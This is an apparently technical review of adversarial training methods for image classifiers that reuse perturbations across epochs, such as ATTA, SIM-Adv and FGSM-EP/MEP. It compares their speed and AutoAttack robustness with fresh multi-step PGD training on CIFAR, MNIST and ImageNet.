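The standard data augmentation for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel border to each 32 × 32 image, crops a 32 × 32 window at a random position, and mirrors the window left to right half the time. This helps the model generalise. It also means that the model almost never sees the same version of an image in two consecutive epochs, since 81 window positions and two orientations give 162 versions of each image.

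ATTA proceeds as follows:

1. Add the border to every training image in advance, and make a second copy of this padded dataset to hold the adversarial versions. At the start the two copies are identical.
2. For each batch, take the clean padded images from one copy and the saved adversarial images from the other.
3. Draw a random window and orientation for each image, and apply the same choice to the clean image and to its saved adversarial version.
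4. Starting from the saved version, take k steps that raise the loss on the current model. After each step, project the result back to within ε of the clean window.
5. Update the weights on the attacked windows.
6. Undo the mirroring, and write each attacked window back into the padded adversarial copy at the position it came from.
7. At fixed intervals, discard the saved perturbations and begin again.

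Write T for the random window and mirroring of this epoch, T⁻¹ for the operation that undoes it, and x̃ for the saved adversarial image. With one step per epoch, steps 3 to 6 amount to

$$x^{adv} = \Pi_{T(x),\,\epsilon}\Big(T(\tilde{x}) + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(\theta, T(\tilde{x}), y)\big)\Big), \qquad \tilde{x} \leftarrow T^{-1}(x^{adv})$$

ATTA centres its projection on the clean window T(x), whereas the SIM-Adv formula does not specify the centre. The program computes the attack with the current weights and updates them before it stores the image, so the saved image is already one update old.

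The weight update in step 5 can follow either of two objectives. Mądry-style training minimises the cross-entropy on the attacked images. TRADES, a popular alternative, separates accuracy from stability:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x^{adv})\big)$$

f(x) is the set of probabilities that the model assigns to the classes. The first term penalises wrong answers on the clean image. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, to penalise any change in the model's probabilities when the attack alters the image. β sets the weight of the second term. Zheng and colleagues built their published code on the TRADES code and provide ATTA for both objectives.

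On CIFAR-10, ATTA used ε = 0.031, a step of 0.015 and a reset every 10 epochs. SIM(2,10) also resets every 10 epochs, with a step of 4/255 (0.0157), so the two groups arrived at almost the same schedule. ATTA adds three repairs for saved perturbations that have become stale, one each for changes in the image, the model and the attack's objective.

### Undoing the augmentation

Zheng and colleagues call steps 3 and 6 together inverse data augmentation. Without them, a perturbation computed for one window would end up on a different one. Two random windows of the same image differ by about 3 pixels in each direction on average, and half the time only one of them is mirrored. A perturbation that raised the loss by changing the edge of a wing would land on the sky next to the wing.

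Zheng and colleagues trained models with and without the inverse step and tested them against PGD-20. The step raised robust accuracy from 42.55% to 50.96% in Mądry-style training and from 48.38% to 54.50% in TRADES. These gains are large for a step that adds almost no computation.

The 42.55% reached with misplaced perturbations is nearly twice what a fresh one-step attack gave in Zheng and colleagues' timing runs and about the same as a fresh three-step attack, so even misplaced perturbations helped about as much as two extra attack steps. Some of the benefit seems to come from starting anywhere in the budget other than the clean image, as with the random start that Wong and colleagues added to FGSM, and the rest comes from the perturbation being in the right place.

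The padded copy only partly solves the problem. On average, a new window shares about 82% of its area with the previous one, so the other 18% or so of its pixels got no attack step in the last epoch. Many of these pixels are in the blank border, where they matter little.

### Four pixels over three epochs

This example shows how the saved perturbation builds up in four neighbouring pixels in a row, A to D. Their clean values are 0.200, 0.500, 0.700 and 0.900 on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget is 0.031 and the step is 0.015, as in Zheng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs. The program mirrors the image only in the second epoch, and the window does not move. The gradient signs are invented.

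| Epoch | Mirrored? | Gradient signs (A, B, C, D) | Total change before projection | Saved perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | +, −, +, − | +0.015, −0.015, +0.015, −0.015 | +0.015, −0.015, +0.015, −0.015 |
| 2 | Yes | +, +, +, − | +0.030, 0.000, +0.030, −0.030 | +0.030, 0.000, +0.030, −0.030 |
| 3 | No | +, +, +, − | +0.045, +0.015, +0.045, −0.045 | +0.031, +0.015, +0.031, −0.031 |

In the first epoch, the attack moves every pixel by one step, and the program saves the row as 0.215, 0.485, 0.715, 0.885. In the second epoch, the program reverses this row to 0.885, 0.715, 0.485, 0.215. The attack takes another step, and the model trains on the result, 0.870, 0.730, 0.500, 0.230. The program then reverses the row again and saves 0.230, 0.500, 0.730, 0.870, so each change is back on its own pixel.

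The gradient at pixel B changed sign between the first two epochs, so B's second step cancelled its first and left it two steps behind the others. By the end of the third epoch, A, C and D would each have moved by 0.045 in total, but the projection limits them to 0.031.

If the program had skipped the turn at the end of the second epoch, the perturbation would have entered the third epoch in the order −0.030, +0.030, 0.000, +0.030. After the third step, A would have been at −0.015 and D at +0.015, both on the wrong side of their clean values.

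If the loss is treated as linear and all four gradients as equally large, the rise in loss is proportional to the sum of each pixel's change times the sign of its gradient. The properly saved perturbation scores 0.031 + 0.015 + 0.031 + 0.031 = 0.108, a single fresh step of 0.015 from the clean image scores 0.060, and the misplaced perturbation scores 0.016. Reuse without the inverse step is therefore worse than a single fresh step in this example, although it was better in the real runs. Unlike this example, real images have thousands of pixels, and the saved orientation happens to be right half the time. A full FGSM step would score 0.124, the highest value possible here, but only because the calculation assumes a linear loss.

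### Resetting when the model has moved on

Resets limit the damage from weight drift because the saved perturbation contains only steps from the current cycle. Zheng and colleagues' example commands test the CIFAR-10 model after epoch 38, so a run has about four cycles. With one step per epoch, each attack gets at most ten steps.

The first epochs after each reset use weak perturbations, and how long this lasts depends on the step size. With ε = 0.031 and a step of 0.015, a pixel reaches almost half the budget in the first epoch and nearly all of it in the second. If the program resets every 10 epochs, one epoch in ten uses a clearly weak attack. With a step of ε/10 and the same interval, the perturbation would reach full size only in the epoch before the next reset. Frequent resets should therefore be paired with large steps, which is another way of stating Liu and colleagues' rule that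 n₂ should exceed n₁.

On MNIST, Zheng and colleagues never reset the perturbation. A plausible reason is that MNIST's ε of 0.3 is about ten times as large as CIFAR-10's. With a step of 0.015 per epoch, a pixel would need 20 epochs to reach the limit, so resetting every 10 epochs would keep each perturbation to at most half of ε. The example command for MNIST tests the model after epoch 60, which allows one unbroken attack of 60 steps. Never resetting also fits their earlier measurement that, on MNIST, attack steps from 39 epochs earlier still contributed to the attack.

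Liu and colleagues did reset the perturbations on MNIST, every 20 epochs, but with steps of 0.03 a pixel needs only 10 epochs to reach the edge of the allowed range. Both settings seem to work, which suggests that MNIST models change slowly enough that the choice matters little. On CIFAR-10, there is less evidence for resets than for the other two repairs, inverse augmentation and the attack loss. The published ablations, which switch off one component at a time, cover only those two, so it is unclear how much robustness the resets add by themselves.

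### Keeping the attack's target fixed

In standard TRADES, the attack searches for a perturbed image whose class probabilities diverge as much as possible from those of the clean image, and the model is trained to reduce that same divergence. This works for a fresh attack because the model stays the same during the search. When the search extends over ten epochs, the clean image's probabilities change from one epoch to the next, so the attack's objective changes too.

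For example, suppose that in epoch 5 the model gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". The attack pushes the output away from that mixture, which can mean away from both classes and towards "frog". By epoch 6 the model gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, and the best way to move the output is now to make "dog" more likely, so the step from epoch 5 was aimed at an outdated goal. By contrast, an attack on the cross-entropy with the correct label always aims to lower the probability of "cat".

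Zheng and colleagues therefore kept the TRADES objective for the weight update but switched the attack to cross-entropy with the fixed label. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 54.50% with the fixed label and 52.08% with the attack that follows the model's own output. This 2.42-point difference is much smaller than the effect of inverse augmentation. This makes sense because the model soon classifies most training images correctly and confidently, so its output nearly matches the label.

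There may be a second reason for the gain. The divergence between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed images is zero, its lowest possible value, when the two images are identical, so its gradient there is also zero. An attack on the divergence therefore has to start from a slightly noisy image, where the first gradient depends heavily on the noise. This has little effect on a fresh ten-step attack, but with one step per epoch, it can spoil the whole first epoch after every reset. The cross-entropy, by contrast, has a useful gradient at the clean image unless the model is extremely sure of its answer.

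### Reuse between epochs or replay within a batch

Free training also refines a perturbation over several weight updates, so both groups distinguished their methods from it. Zheng and colleagues note that ATTA builds up a perturbation over epochs, while free training does so over repeated passes on one minibatch. Liu and colleagues learned of free training while preparing SIM-Adv, reimplemented it, and included it in their tests. The table compares the two designs for CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, where m is the number of replays.

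| | Free training | SIM-Adv and ATTA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates between two uses of a perturbation | 1 | 391 on average |
| Updates in a row on the same images | m | 1 |
| Version of the image at the next use | The same | A new window and orientation (ATTA) |
| Pairs of passes per weight update | 1 | 2 |

In free training, a replayed perturbation has almost no time to go stale, and the method needs neither storage nor inverse augmentation. But it gets a stronger attack only by replaying each batch more often, which leaves fewer passes over the data for the same total number of updates. With 80 updates per image and m = 8, free training goes through the dataset 10 times. For the same number of forward and backward passes, ATTA-1 makes 40 updates per image, each on a newly augmented version, and its attacks can still build up over ten epochs.

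One of Liu and colleagues' two objections to replay is that several updates in a row on one batch can make the model forget what it has learned from the others, a risk that Shafahi and colleagues themselves had pointed out. SIM-Adv avoids this risk by leaving the order of training unchanged. Liu and colleagues did not test for forgetting directly, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difference forgetting explains.

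Their other objection is to the step size in free training, which moves each pixel by the full ε at every replay. If a pixel starts at its clean value, its perturbation can only be −ε, 0 or +ε. Steps of ε/2 would allow five values, and steps of ε/10 would allow 21. Liu and colleagues argue that the large steps keep free training from exploring most of the perturbations within the budget.

Their results on the greyscale datasets fit this explanation. On MNIST, free training kept 95.94% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.70% under PGD, the same pattern as in catastrophic overfitting, while SIM-Adv with its finer steps kept 92.89% under PGD. On CIFAR-10, where SIM-Adv had just five values per pixel, free training did much better and finished only five points behind it. The MNIST failure comes from Liu and colleagues' reimplementation of free training, and Shafahi and colleagues claimed robustness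 comparable to PGD training for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

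## Does reuse match training on fresh multi-step attacks?

Zheng and colleagues reported that ATTA beat training on fresh attacks in both speed and robustness. On CIFAR-10, their one-step version, ATTA-1, trained in 134 minutes and reached 50.96% accuracy under PGD-20, while training on fresh PGD-10 attacks took 2,027 minutes and reached 47.07%. In later tests, where both methods appear to train for the same number of epochs, ATTA-1 is four to five times as fast as PGD-10, but its robust accuracy is 3.5 to 4.4 points lower at the usual budget.

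### The original results

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers. "Mądry" and "TRADES" are the two training objectives that ATTA supports.

| Objective | Training attack | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry | Fresh PGD-10 | 47.07% |
| | ATTA-1 | 50.96% |
| | ATTA-10 | 54.33% |
| TRADES | Fresh PGD-10 | 56.6% |
| | ATTA-1 | 54.50% |

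In the original paper, both versions of ATTA outperformed fresh attacks with the Mądry objective, and ATTA-10 did so by more than 7 points in 690 minutes of training. But with TRADES, ATTA-1 fell about 2 points short of fresh PGD-10.

Zheng and colleagues also compared ATTA-1 with fresh PGD-40 on MNIST, where ATTA-1 trained in 297 seconds. They reported savings of 12.2 times on MNIST and 14.1 times on CIFAR-10. These figures are the time saved divided by ATTA-1's training time, which is one less than the ratio of the two training times. On CIFAR-10, fresh training took 15.1 times as long as ATTA-1 (2,027 versus 134), which gives a saving of 14.1. On MNIST the ratio is 13.2, so PGD-40 took about 3,920 seconds.

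Their ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50 and ε = 2/255. The results below are from another group, which later trained ATTA in the same setting and tested it with stronger attacks.

### Where the speed-up comes from

ATTA-10 finished training in 690 minutes, 2.9 times as fast as fresh PGD-10 (2,027 minutes), although both take ten attack steps and one weight update per batch and so should take about the same time per epoch. Reusing perturbations can't explain this gap, because ATTA-10 doesn't skip any steps. Only the further 5.1-fold speedup from ATTA-10 to ATTA-1 comes from taking fewer steps. Together, the two speedups make ATTA-1 15.1 times as fast as fresh PGD-10.

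Each extra attack step added about 177 minutes to a fresh run but only about 62 minutes to an ATTA run, a ratio of 2.9 that likely comes from a shorter training schedule. Subtracting one step from ATTA-1's total leaves about 72 minutes for the weight updates, compared with the 214 minutes that Zheng and colleagues measured for fresh PGD-10, a ratio of 3.0. Fewer epochs would shorten the attack and the weight updates by the same factor, consistent with these ratios, whereas a faster attack would shorten only the attack time.

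ATTA trained for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10, a schedule taken from *You Only Propagate Once* (2019), which introduced YOPO, another method for reducing the computation in adversarial training. That paper trained YOPO for 40 epochs and its PGD baseline for 105 "as a common practice", which alone would give a factor of 2.6. To account for the full 2.9, Zheng and colleagues' fresh runs would need to have lasted about 117 epochs. That is close enough to 105 that the schedule probably explains most or all of the factor.

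Training on fresh attacks can also use a short schedule, so the time a short schedule saves shouldn't be credited to reuse. With a well-chosen learning rate, Wong and colleagues' PGD-7 run reached 45% robust accuracy in only 10 epochs. Reuse therefore accounts for a factor of about 5 in the speed-up, close to the 5.5 expected from the k + 1 rule for going from ten steps to one (11 pairs of forward and backward passes against 2).

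The pattern is reversed on MNIST. The table splits each speed-up slightly differently, with fresh one-step training as the intermediate point, so that the same calculation works for both datasets.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh multi-step training | 2,027 minutes (PGD-10) | about 3,920 seconds (PGD-40) |
| Fresh one-step training | 435 minutes | 226 seconds |
| ATTA-1 | 134 minutes | 297 seconds |
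| Total speed-up of ATTA-1 | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Factor from taking fewer steps | 4.7 | 17.3 |
| Factor from everything else | 3.2 | 0.76 |

On CIFAR-10, this route gives almost the same split as before. On MNIST, all of the gain comes from taking fewer steps, and the other factor works against ATTA, which took 71 seconds (31%) longer than fresh one-step training. The extra time could come from a longer schedule or from reading and writing the saved images, which matters more when an epoch lasts only a few seconds. The slowdown matters little in practice, because fresh one-step training gave almost no robustness on MNIST in Liu and colleagues' tests.

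### Was the fresh baseline overfitted?

The long schedule may also have made the fresh baseline less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues and measured robustness on the test images throughout. Soon after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, the model misclassified 43.2% of test images under PGD-10. This error rate rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on the attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting, which is different from catastrophic overfitting.

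Rice and colleagues' model had 56.8% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint and 48.6% at its last. Zheng and colleagues' fresh baseline, at 47.07%, looks like a model from the end of a long run. Both versions of ATTA beat Rice and colleagues' last checkpoint, but neither beat the best one. The comparison is rough, because Rice and colleagues attacked with 10 steps instead of 20 and chose the best checkpoint by its score on the test images, which slightly inflates its accuracy. Still, stopping at the best checkpoint raised robust accuracy by 8.2 points, more than ATTA-10's lead over fresh PGD-10.

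ATTA's schedule gives it much the same benefit as stopping early. The 40-epoch schedule in *You Only Propagate Once* cuts the learning rate at epochs 30 and 36. Zheng and colleagues' example command tests the model from epoch 38, so if ATTA used the same cuts, it had eight epochs to overfit after the first one. The PGD baseline's 105-epoch schedule makes its first cut at epoch 79, which leaves 26 epochs.

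The TRADES results fit this explanation. The 56.6% for fresh PGD-10 comes from the TRADES paper, which reported it as a robust error of 43.4%. According to Rice and colleagues, TRADES reached it only by using an early checkpoint, and its robust accuracy was 49.4% when they trained it to the end. ATTA-1's 54.50% is below the early-checkpoint result but about 5 points above the fully trained one. The fresh baseline that ATTA did beat had probably trained too long.

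There is also reason to doubt that ATTA-10's 7-point lead came from stronger attacks. A fresh ten-step attack already reaches the flat part of the loss curve, and in Zheng and colleagues' own runs, going from five fresh steps to ten added only 3.5 points. Carrying the attack over from earlier epochs should add less than that.

Early stopping later became standard practice, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes it as a default option in adversarial training. In its 400-epoch runs without extra generated images, the best checkpoints came at epochs 86 and 88. Zheng and colleagues published their results before Rice and colleagues described the problem, so their baseline followed normal practice at the time.

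### Were the test attacks strong enough?

Zheng and colleagues also tested ATTA-10 against PGD-100 and CW-20. CW-20 normally means 20 steps of PGD on Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's loss, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the wrong ones. ATTA-10 kept 52.6% accuracy under PGD-100 but 75.37% under CW-20.

At least 22.8% of the test images were therefore classified correctly under CW-20 but misclassified under PGD-100. An attack that misses so many known adversarial examples was either badly tuned or set up differently from what its name implies, so the 75.37% accuracy under CW-20 is almost no evidence of how robust the model is. The PGD-100 accuracy is a better guide. It was 1.7 points below the PGD-20 accuracy, so PGD-20 also missed some adversarial examples.

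Croce and Hein released AutoAttack about three months after Zheng and colleagues published their paper. In 8 of Croce and Hein's 49 cases, it lowered the reported robust accuracy by more than 30 points. Testing with AutoAttack is especially important for a method that trains on one-step attacks because of the risk of catastrophic overfitting.

### Independent tests with AutoAttack

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, trained ATTA-1 and fresh PGD-10 on the same hardware and tested both with AutoAttack. They cut ATTA's schedule to 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), lowered its learning rate at epochs 24 and 28, and used an attack step of 4/255. They did not use early stopping.

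They give no epoch count for PGD-10, but the times suggest that it also trained for 30 epochs. On WRN-28-10, a wide network slightly shallower than Zheng and colleagues', PGD-10 took 8.49 hours and ATTA-1 took 1.70 hours, a ratio of 5.0. On the smaller ResNet-18, the ratio was 4.1. If PGD-10 had trained for 105 epochs, the ratio on the wide network would have been closer to 19. These timings are the best confirmation that reuse itself speeds up training by a factor of about 5.

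The table compares the two methods at several budgets.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Clean accuracy, fresh PGD-10 | Clean accuracy, ATTA-1 | AA, fresh PGD-10 | AA, ATTA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 80.13% | 82.16% | 45.97% | 42.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 85.00% | 85.90% | 51.27% | 46.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | WRN-28-10 | 76.49% | 80.05% | 36.95% | 29.85% |
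| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | WRN-28-10 | 66.57% | 72.90% | 27.24% | 19.11% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 54.08% | 57.21% | 23.04% | 21.03% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 60.04% | 63.04% | 27.11% | 24.42% |

Training with fresh PGD-10 gave higher robustness than ATTA-1 in every row, but ATTA-1 gave higher clean accuracy. Models trained on weaker attacks are usually less robust and more accurate on clean data, as the one-step model in Zheng and colleagues' timing runs was.

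The change from the original results came almost entirely from the baseline, training on fresh PGD-10 attacks. ATTA-1 scored 50.96% under PGD-20 in Zheng and colleagues' test. In the new test it scored 51.52% under PGD-10 and 48.94% under PGD-50, so its robustness was about the same. The baseline rose from 47.07% under PGD-20 to 55.51% under PGD-10 and 53.53% under PGD-50. The networks differ a little, but a shallower network is unlikely to explain a gain of 6 to 8 points for one method and none for the other. The gain is about the size of the overfitting that Rice and colleagues measured.

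On WRN-28-10 at ε = 8/255, switching from PGD-50 to AutoAttack lowered accuracy by similar amounts for ATTA-1 (2.1 points) and fresh PGD-10 training (2.3 points). This is good evidence that ATTA's robustness is real and doesn't depend on uninformative gradients. Other one-step methods can lose far more. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that its own one-step method fell from 51.31% under PGD-50 to 42.43% under AutoAttack on the same type of network at the same ε.

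The gap between reuse and fresh attacks grew with the budget on CIFAR-10. On the wide network, it was 4.4 points at ε = 8/255, 7.1 at 12/255 and 8.1 at 16/255, where ATTA-1 reached only 70% of fresh PGD-10's robust accuracy. The step size may partly explain this. If Huang and colleagues kept the step at 4/255 for every budget, a pixel needed two epochs after each reset to reach the edge of the smallest budget and four to reach the edge of the largest, so the model spent more of its training on weak attacks at larger budgets. The loss also curves more within a larger budget, which makes each single step less accurate. On CIFAR-100, the gap stayed between 1.7 and 2.9 points on both networks at budgets from 4/255 to 12/255.

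Huang and colleagues were introducing a rival method based on ATTA, so they had no particular reason to tune ATTA, and they trained it for 30 epochs instead of the 40 its designers used. They also did not test MNIST or ATTA-10. If ATTA-10's 52.6% under PGD-100 dropped by the same two points under AutoAttack as the other models' results did, it would be roughly 50%, about what fresh PGD-10 reached. In that case, ten reused steps give about the same robustness as ten fresh ones for about the same computation, and reuse is useful only when it allows fewer steps.

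The University of Michigan still claims in *ATTA*, a listing in its catalogue of available inventions, that the method cuts training time "while maintaining or improving model robustness". The results of Huang and colleagues support the claim about training time but not the one about robustness.

### ImageNet without a multi-step baseline

Huang and colleagues lacked the compute to train with PGD-10 on ImageNet, so they compared ATTA-1 with methods that need less compute, running each on two graphics cards. They trained ATTA-1 for 90 epochs and shrank the saved perturbations to fit in memory. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

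| Training method | AA at ε = 2/255 | AA at ε = 4/255 | Training time at ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 40.80% | 22.40% | 108.3 hours |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.58% | 0.00% | 115.0 hours |
| ATTA-1 | 45.00% | 29.46% | 111.7 hours |

With nearly the same computation, ATTA-1 was the most robust of the three at both budgets, and it didn't collapse at the larger one as FGSM did. But the table doesn't measure how much robustness it gave up relative to training on fresh multi-step attacks. By the k + 1 rule, a PGD-10 run of the same length would have taken about 610 hours on the same two cards.

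Rice and colleagues offer a rough substitute. Their PGD-trained ImageNet model at ε = 4/255 had a robust accuracy of 37.3% at its best checkpoint and an average of 14.5% over the last five epochs. ATTA-1 reached 35.13% under PGD-10 at the end of its training. The two experiments were not set up to match, so the two-point gap is only suggestive. Still, the results indicate that reuse performed well on ImageNet, and that comparing it with a fresh baseline trained to the end without early stopping could have made it look far better than it is.

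### How large is the gap by current standards?

Results for fresh PGD training vary widely, so whether ATTA matches it depends partly on which result you compare it with. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reproduced Mądry-style training on WRN-34-10 and got 46.26% under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues got 51.27% with the shallower WRN-28-10. ATTA-1's 46.84% is about the same as the first result and clearly below the second. The second is the better comparison because Huang and colleagues trained both methods themselves.

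Changes to the training objective can matter more than the choice between fresh and reused attacks. In the 2024 paper's comparison, TRADES reached 51.75% on WRN-34-10, and a TRADES variant that also perturbs the model's weights during training had a published figure of 57.10%.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) uses PGD training with weight averaging as its multi-step reference. Weight averaging tests a running average of the model's weights from training. It doesn't depend on where the attack starts, so ATTA could use it too. The reference reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in 7,027 seconds. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images, it reached 19.77% in more than 28,000 seconds. Several newer one-step methods came close to or passed 50% on CIFAR-10 in a third to a half of the reference's time.

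## Can reuse keep one-step training from collapsing?

Besides saving attack steps, reusing perturbations may keep one-step training from collapsing. At the larger of two ImageNet budgets, ATTA-1 stayed robust while the robust accuracy of FGSM from a random start fell to 0.00%. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set out to prevent this kind of collapse. Their best version reached 49.00% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 73 minutes of training, about the same as multi-step training with fresh perturbations reached in 265 minutes. In their tests, starting from a saved perturbation was enough to prevent the collapse, but more of the robustness came from an added loss term, which also works without saved perturbations.

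### What fails during the collapse

Jia and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with several attacks. Throughout training, they recorded how often each attack's training examples fooled the model and how accurate the model was under PGD-10. The attack's success rate dropped sharply at epoch 20 for FGSM from the clean image and at epoch 74 for FGSM from a random start, and robust accuracy fell to zero in both runs. Training with two-step PGD did not collapse, and after 110 epochs some of its examples still fooled the model.

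The drop can't mean that the models had become more robust, because PGD-10 succeeded on almost every image while the training attack failed.

Teymourian and colleagues examined where a collapsed model makes its errors. They trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and then moved images by different amounts along the sign of the gradient. Accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but stayed unexpectedly high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. FGSM always moves images by the same large amount, so the model can learn to classify them correctly at that distance but not at smaller ones. PGD takes smaller steps and finds the errors at those smaller distances.

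They also found a warning sign they call PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the input gradients at the start and end of the attack step. A value near 1 means that the gradient barely changed direction during the step. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, while accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged only around batch 3,825. The loss surface therefore bends before the attack fails, but curves plotted once per epoch are too coarse to show this. The falling success rate is probably more a symptom of the collapse than its cause.

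Jia and colleagues based their remedy on the two-step run. They treated two-step PGD as FGSM that starts from an adversarial point, and reasoned that a better start might prevent the collapse. But two-step PGD usually differs from FGSM in step size as well. Teymourian and colleagues use two steps of 4/255, while random-start FGSM normally takes one step of 10/255. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that FGSM with a step of 4/255 does not collapse, and that collapse is more likely with larger steps from the clean image. Some of the stability of two-step PGD may therefore come from its smaller steps.

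Two-step PGD needs three forward-backward passes per batch, and FGSM needs two. A saved perturbation is already adversarial, so reusing it avoids the third pass.

### Starting from earlier attacks

FGSM-EP starts each attack from the perturbation of the previous epoch (EP). With t counting epochs,

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

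where Π clips every pixel's total change to within ε. This is the attack step of ATTA-1 without the bookkeeping for random crops and mirroring. Jia and colleagues don't cite ATTA or SIM-Adv, and they test neither.

Starting from a saved perturbation changes the effect of a large step. If the step size α equals ε, a pixel saved at +ε stays there when its gradient is still positive and returns to its clean value when the gradient has turned negative. In the second case, plain FGSM would move the pixel to −ε. Attacks that start from saved perturbations therefore vary more in size from pixel to pixel, which should make it harder for the model to overfit to a single perturbation size.

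FGSM-MEP adds momentum (M), a running sum of past gradient signs. For each image, the program saves a starting point η and a sum m:

$$s_t = \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta_t, y)\big), \qquad m_{t+1} = \mu\, m_t + s_t$$

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}(\eta_t + \alpha\, s_t), \qquad \eta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(\eta_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

The model trains on δ, which follows the current gradient. The next epoch's attack starts from η, which follows the accumulated direction. Jia and colleagues set the decay factor μ to 0.3.

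With μ = 0.3, the printed equations make FGSM-MEP identical to FGSM-EP, except at pixels where the gradient is exactly zero. Elsewhere, each sign s is +1 or −1, so the magnitude of m can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. The old part of the sum, μm, then has a magnitude of at most 0.43, which is too small to reverse the new sign. The sign of m therefore always equals the current sign, and η equals δ. Momentum could change the result in these equations only if μ were above 0.5.

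The two methods' reported results differ, so the experiments probably accumulated the gradients themselves instead of their signs, which also fits the paper's description in words. If so, an old gradient can outweigh the current one. With μ = 0.3, the previous epoch's gradient at a pixel would need to have the opposite sign and be more than 3.3 times as large. Even so, only the last few epochs have much effect, since a gradient from three epochs earlier has a weight of 0.027.

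### Penalising a change in the predictions

The other ingredient is a term in the training loss that compares the model's predictions at the two ends of the attack step:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{adv}, y) + \lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta_{adv}) - f(x+\delta_{start})\big\|_2^2$$

Here δ_start is the starting point, δ_adv is the perturbation after the step, and λ is 10. Suppose f gives class probabilities, and the step changes the probability of "cat" from 0.7 to 0.5 and that of "dog" from 0.3 to 0.5. The squared distance is 0.08, so the penalty adds 0.8 to a cross-entropy of 0.69. Even a moderate change in the predictions therefore adds about as much to the loss as the classification error does.

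This discourages the abrupt changes in prediction over short distances that Teymourian and colleagues saw in collapsed models. An earlier method, GAT, uses the same kind of penalty but compares the attacked image with the clean one, according to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*.

The saved start adds no measurable training time, but the penalty raised the total on CIFAR-10 from 51 to 73 minutes. A third pair of passes per batch would have added about 25 minutes, so the complete method needs roughly as much computation as training with two-step PGD. Two-step PGD also resisted the collapse, which makes it the natural comparison, but Jia and colleagues left it out of their tables of results.

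### Robustness at the usual budget

Jia and colleagues trained every model for 110 epochs at ε = 8/255 and divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 105. They reported results for the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy and for the last checkpoint. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for both checkpoints and clean accuracy for the best one. FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP include the penalty.

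| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | AA, best checkpoint | AA, last checkpoint | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fresh PGD | 82.32% | 48.68% | 48.93% | 265 |
| | FGSM, random start | 73.81% | 37.07% | 0.00% | 51 |
| | FGSM-EP | 82.75% | 47.94% | 46.83% | 73 |
| | FGSM-MEP | 81.72% | 49.00% | 49.00% | 73 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fresh PGD | 57.52% | 25.48% | 25.48% | 284 |
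| | FGSM, random start | 49.85% | 18.29% | 0.00% | 70 |
| | FGSM-EP | 57.74% | 24.39% | 24.39% | 83 |
| | FGSM-MEP | 58.78% | 25.67% | 25.42% | 83 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Fresh PGD | 43.60% | 16.00% | 12.84% | 1,833 |
| | FGSM, random start | 44.98% | 14.08% | 0.00% | 339 |
| | FGSM-MEP | 43.32% | 17.56% | 15.50% | 458 |

The CIFAR models are ResNet-18s and the Tiny-ImageNet models are the closely related PreActResNet-18s. The table omits FGSM-EP on Tiny-ImageNet because its printed best-checkpoint row is identical to another variant's, probably because of a copying error. Neither method appears in the full ImageNet tests because storing a perturbation for every image took too much memory.

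Random-start FGSM collapsed on all three datasets, but neither history-based method did. On the two CIFAR datasets, FGSM-MEP matched fresh PGD, with a lead of 0.3 points or less at the best checkpoint. NuAT, a one-step method that also penalises changes in the predictions, reached 49.09% on CIFAR-10 in 104 minutes, but only 11.32% on CIFAR-100.

On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-MEP led by 1.6 points at the best checkpoint and 2.7 at the last. Both methods lost robustness between the two checkpoints, as in the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues described.

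Weaker test attacks make FGSM-MEP look better than it is. On CIFAR-10, it led fresh PGD by 1.6 points under PGD-50 but by only 0.3 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the lead shrank from 2.3 points to 0.2.

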